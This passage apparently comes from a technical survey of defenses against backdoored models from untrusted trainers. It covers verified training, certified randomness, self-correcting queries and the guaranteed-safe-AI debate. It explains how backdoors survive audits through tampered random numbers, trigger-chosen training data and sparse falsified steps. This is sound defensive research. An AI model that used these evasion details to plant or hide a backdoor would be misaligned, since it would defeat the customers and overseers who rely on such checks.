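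More noise is not always an option. The Fourier key in the earlier example has length 20, but a random shift of length 1 already makes that classifier's answers almost random, so noise strong enough to mask the key would make the classifier useless.

### Proofs of correct training

A customer can also demand evidence that the trainer followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof can provide this without revealing the data or the weights. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a network, because training is long and usually random, and each step depends on the last. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work dealt with simple models such as decision trees, and that these proofs generally reveal the training method.

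*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a proof system that takes just under a second per training step for a network of 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a network of two billion weights would need about three minutes per step, and training usually takes many thousands of steps.

Their own method is much cheaper because it checks only a sample of steps:

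1. At every step, the trainer's computer records short fingerprints of the weights and of the data it used, and adds them to a signed chain of records.
2. The system picks some steps at random and repeats them to see whether the declared procedure gives the recorded result.
3. A verifier checks the chain and confirms that it ends in the delivered weights. The verifier can also ask whether a particular document was in the training data.

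For a language model with two billion weights, this made training at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

Sampling works best against trainers who cheat often. If the system repeats one step in 100, a trainer who falsifies 500 steps has about a 0.7 percent chance (0.99^500) that none of them will be repeated. The chance is 99 percent for a trainer who falsifies only one step, so a customer who fears a single large change to the weights needs the system to repeat a larger share of the steps.

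The practical version also depends on obfuscated code that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot extract or imitate this code. Their proof assumes a stronger but slower cryptographic component in place of this code.

None of these safeguards stops a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers, as in the Fourier backdoor and the collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Liu and Sharma's verifier has the starting weights, but detecting this tampering would also require knowing where they came from.

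Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove they were drawn properly, or that several servers could generate them together. In a simple version of the last method, each server picks a random string and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the string without revealing it. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. If every server reveals its string, the result is random as long as at least one server was honest, because the others had to commit before seeing its string.

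A trainer who must follow the procedure with certified random numbers can still influence the data. Kaneko's theorem limits what poisoned labels alone can install, but training inputs chosen with a secret trigger rule in mind remain a danger, as does any outside service the model consults when it runs.

The customer must also know which procedure to demand. A bank that hires Snoogle for its computing power can specify the procedure itself. If the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle designs the procedure too, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder.

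### Answering one question through random others

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong, without finding out where it goes wrong. Suppose a program should compute *f*(*x*) = 7*x* modulo 101 but gives the wrong answer for 42. For any *u*, *f*(*x*) equals *f*(*u*) + *f*(*x* − *u*) modulo 101. So we can find *f*(42) by picking a random *u*, say 60, and running the program on 60 and on 42 − 60, which is 83 modulo 101. The program returns 16 and 76, which add up to 92, the correct value of *f*(42).

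Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the maker cannot arrange for them to hit the trigger. If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, one calculation is wrong with probability at most 2ε. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error extremely unlikely. The method uses only the program's answers, so it works equally well on readable code, obfuscated code and networks.

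*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to trained models. Its method requires the model to be accurate on most inputs, which a customer can test, and assumes the true answers have a certain mathematical structure. It makes no assumption about how the model works inside.

Their simplest case is a linear function, such as the bank's loan limit of 3 × income − debt. Suppose a network computes the limit correctly for nearly everyone but gives $900,000 to an applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $10,000. The bank picks two random points on a line through this applicant's data and asks about those:

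| Income | Debt | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| $80,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

Along this line, the limit rises by $20,000 for every $10,000 of income. The bank extends the line back to an income of $50,000 and gets the correct limit, $140,000, without running the network on the applicant's data. It then repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

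Each point the method uses must look like a random input on its own, or the attacker could corrupt the region where the points tend to fall. Noise averaging has this weakness because it uses only inputs near the suspicious one.

For every input, even one the attacker picked, the result is then almost certain to be within a chosen error δ of a clean model's answer. The number of queries does not grow with *n*, the number of values in each input, whereas learning a new linear function needs at least about *n* examples. But the theorem requires inputs spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, and a model accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on nearly all of them. With 100 values per input and a tolerated error of $1,000, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents. A refined version reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true data is not malicious.

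For polynomials of degree *d*, the bank would ask about *d* + 1 points on each line. The errors grow much faster, roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *d*. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable if the bank has only the model's answers.

Their third case covers certain yes-or-no rules. Any rule based on *n* yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of yes answers to some of the questions is odd or even. The method works if no parity in the sum has a very small weight, as in shallow decision trees. It has two stages:

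1. Query the suspicious model to find the parities with substantial weight. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm does this without going through all 2^*n* of them.
2. Estimate their weights from new, trustworthy examples, and build a new model from the result.

If the suspicious model is accurate enough, its maker cannot add a parity to the list or remove one. The new model therefore has almost the same probability distribution whether or not the old one had a backdoor, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The method takes polynomial time for trees whose depth is the logarithm of *n*, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such trees from random examples alone.

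This theorem also requires very high accuracy. For decision trees of depth at most five, it allows errors on only about one input in 37,000, and the inputs must be uniformly random. Image classifiers make errors far more often than that.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that for rules without any structure, queries to the suspicious model help no more than new training examples, so the customer might as well train a new model. It is not known whether recognizing pictures or writing text has enough structure. The method also corrects only answers. A program could return correct answers and still leak data, so its user would have to limit its access as well.

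### Which safeguards work for code and for networks

| Safeguard | Code | Networks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof against a specification | Yes | Only small networks or simple properties | Anything the specification omits, and bugs in the checker |
| Restricted language | Yes | No | Wrong answers |
| Limited access | Yes | Yes | Wrong answers |
| Independent rewriting | Yes | No, for lack of a specification | Flaws in the specification |
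| Noise averaging | If nearby inputs should get similar answers | On the same condition | Triggers larger than the noise |
| Verified training with certified randomness | No | Yes | Harmful training data or procedures |
| Random related queries | For functions with suitable structure | On the same condition | Leaks and other side effects |

More safeguards are available for code mainly because people can often specify what a program should do, whereas developers usually train a network because they cannot specify the task. If a synthesizer writes a program for such a task, that program has no specification either, so writing it as code does not give its users the protections in the first and fourth rows.

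### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs would let people use programs written by AI systems they do not trust or even understand, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to systems that act in the world. Its approach combines a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

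Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification or the world model. Nobody has a formal definition of harm to people that covers everything we would want to prevent. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model accurately, and that we cannot measure the state of the world precisely enough. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't rule out tampering with the machine itself.

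Hertzbleed is a small-scale example that supports the critics. The code took the same number of steps for every key, but the physical processor still leaked the key. The usual reply is that a world model can be made cautious by allowing for more uncertainty than really exists. That may work for a processor or a medical pump. For a system that advises a government or talks to millions of people, a model cautious enough to be reliable would probably rule out almost everything useful.

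Supporters of proofs have the better case for narrow properties. Testers found no bugs in the verified part of lean-zip in 105 million runs, and AI has improved at writing proofs faster than the critics' arguments about cost would suggest. But a better proof writer does not make the specification more complete, and every omission from it is more dangerous when the writer is hostile. A proof can rule out a flaw that its user has not found, but only if someone has anticipated that kind of harm. The bank could exclude the leak from its sorting routine only because someone had thought of timing.
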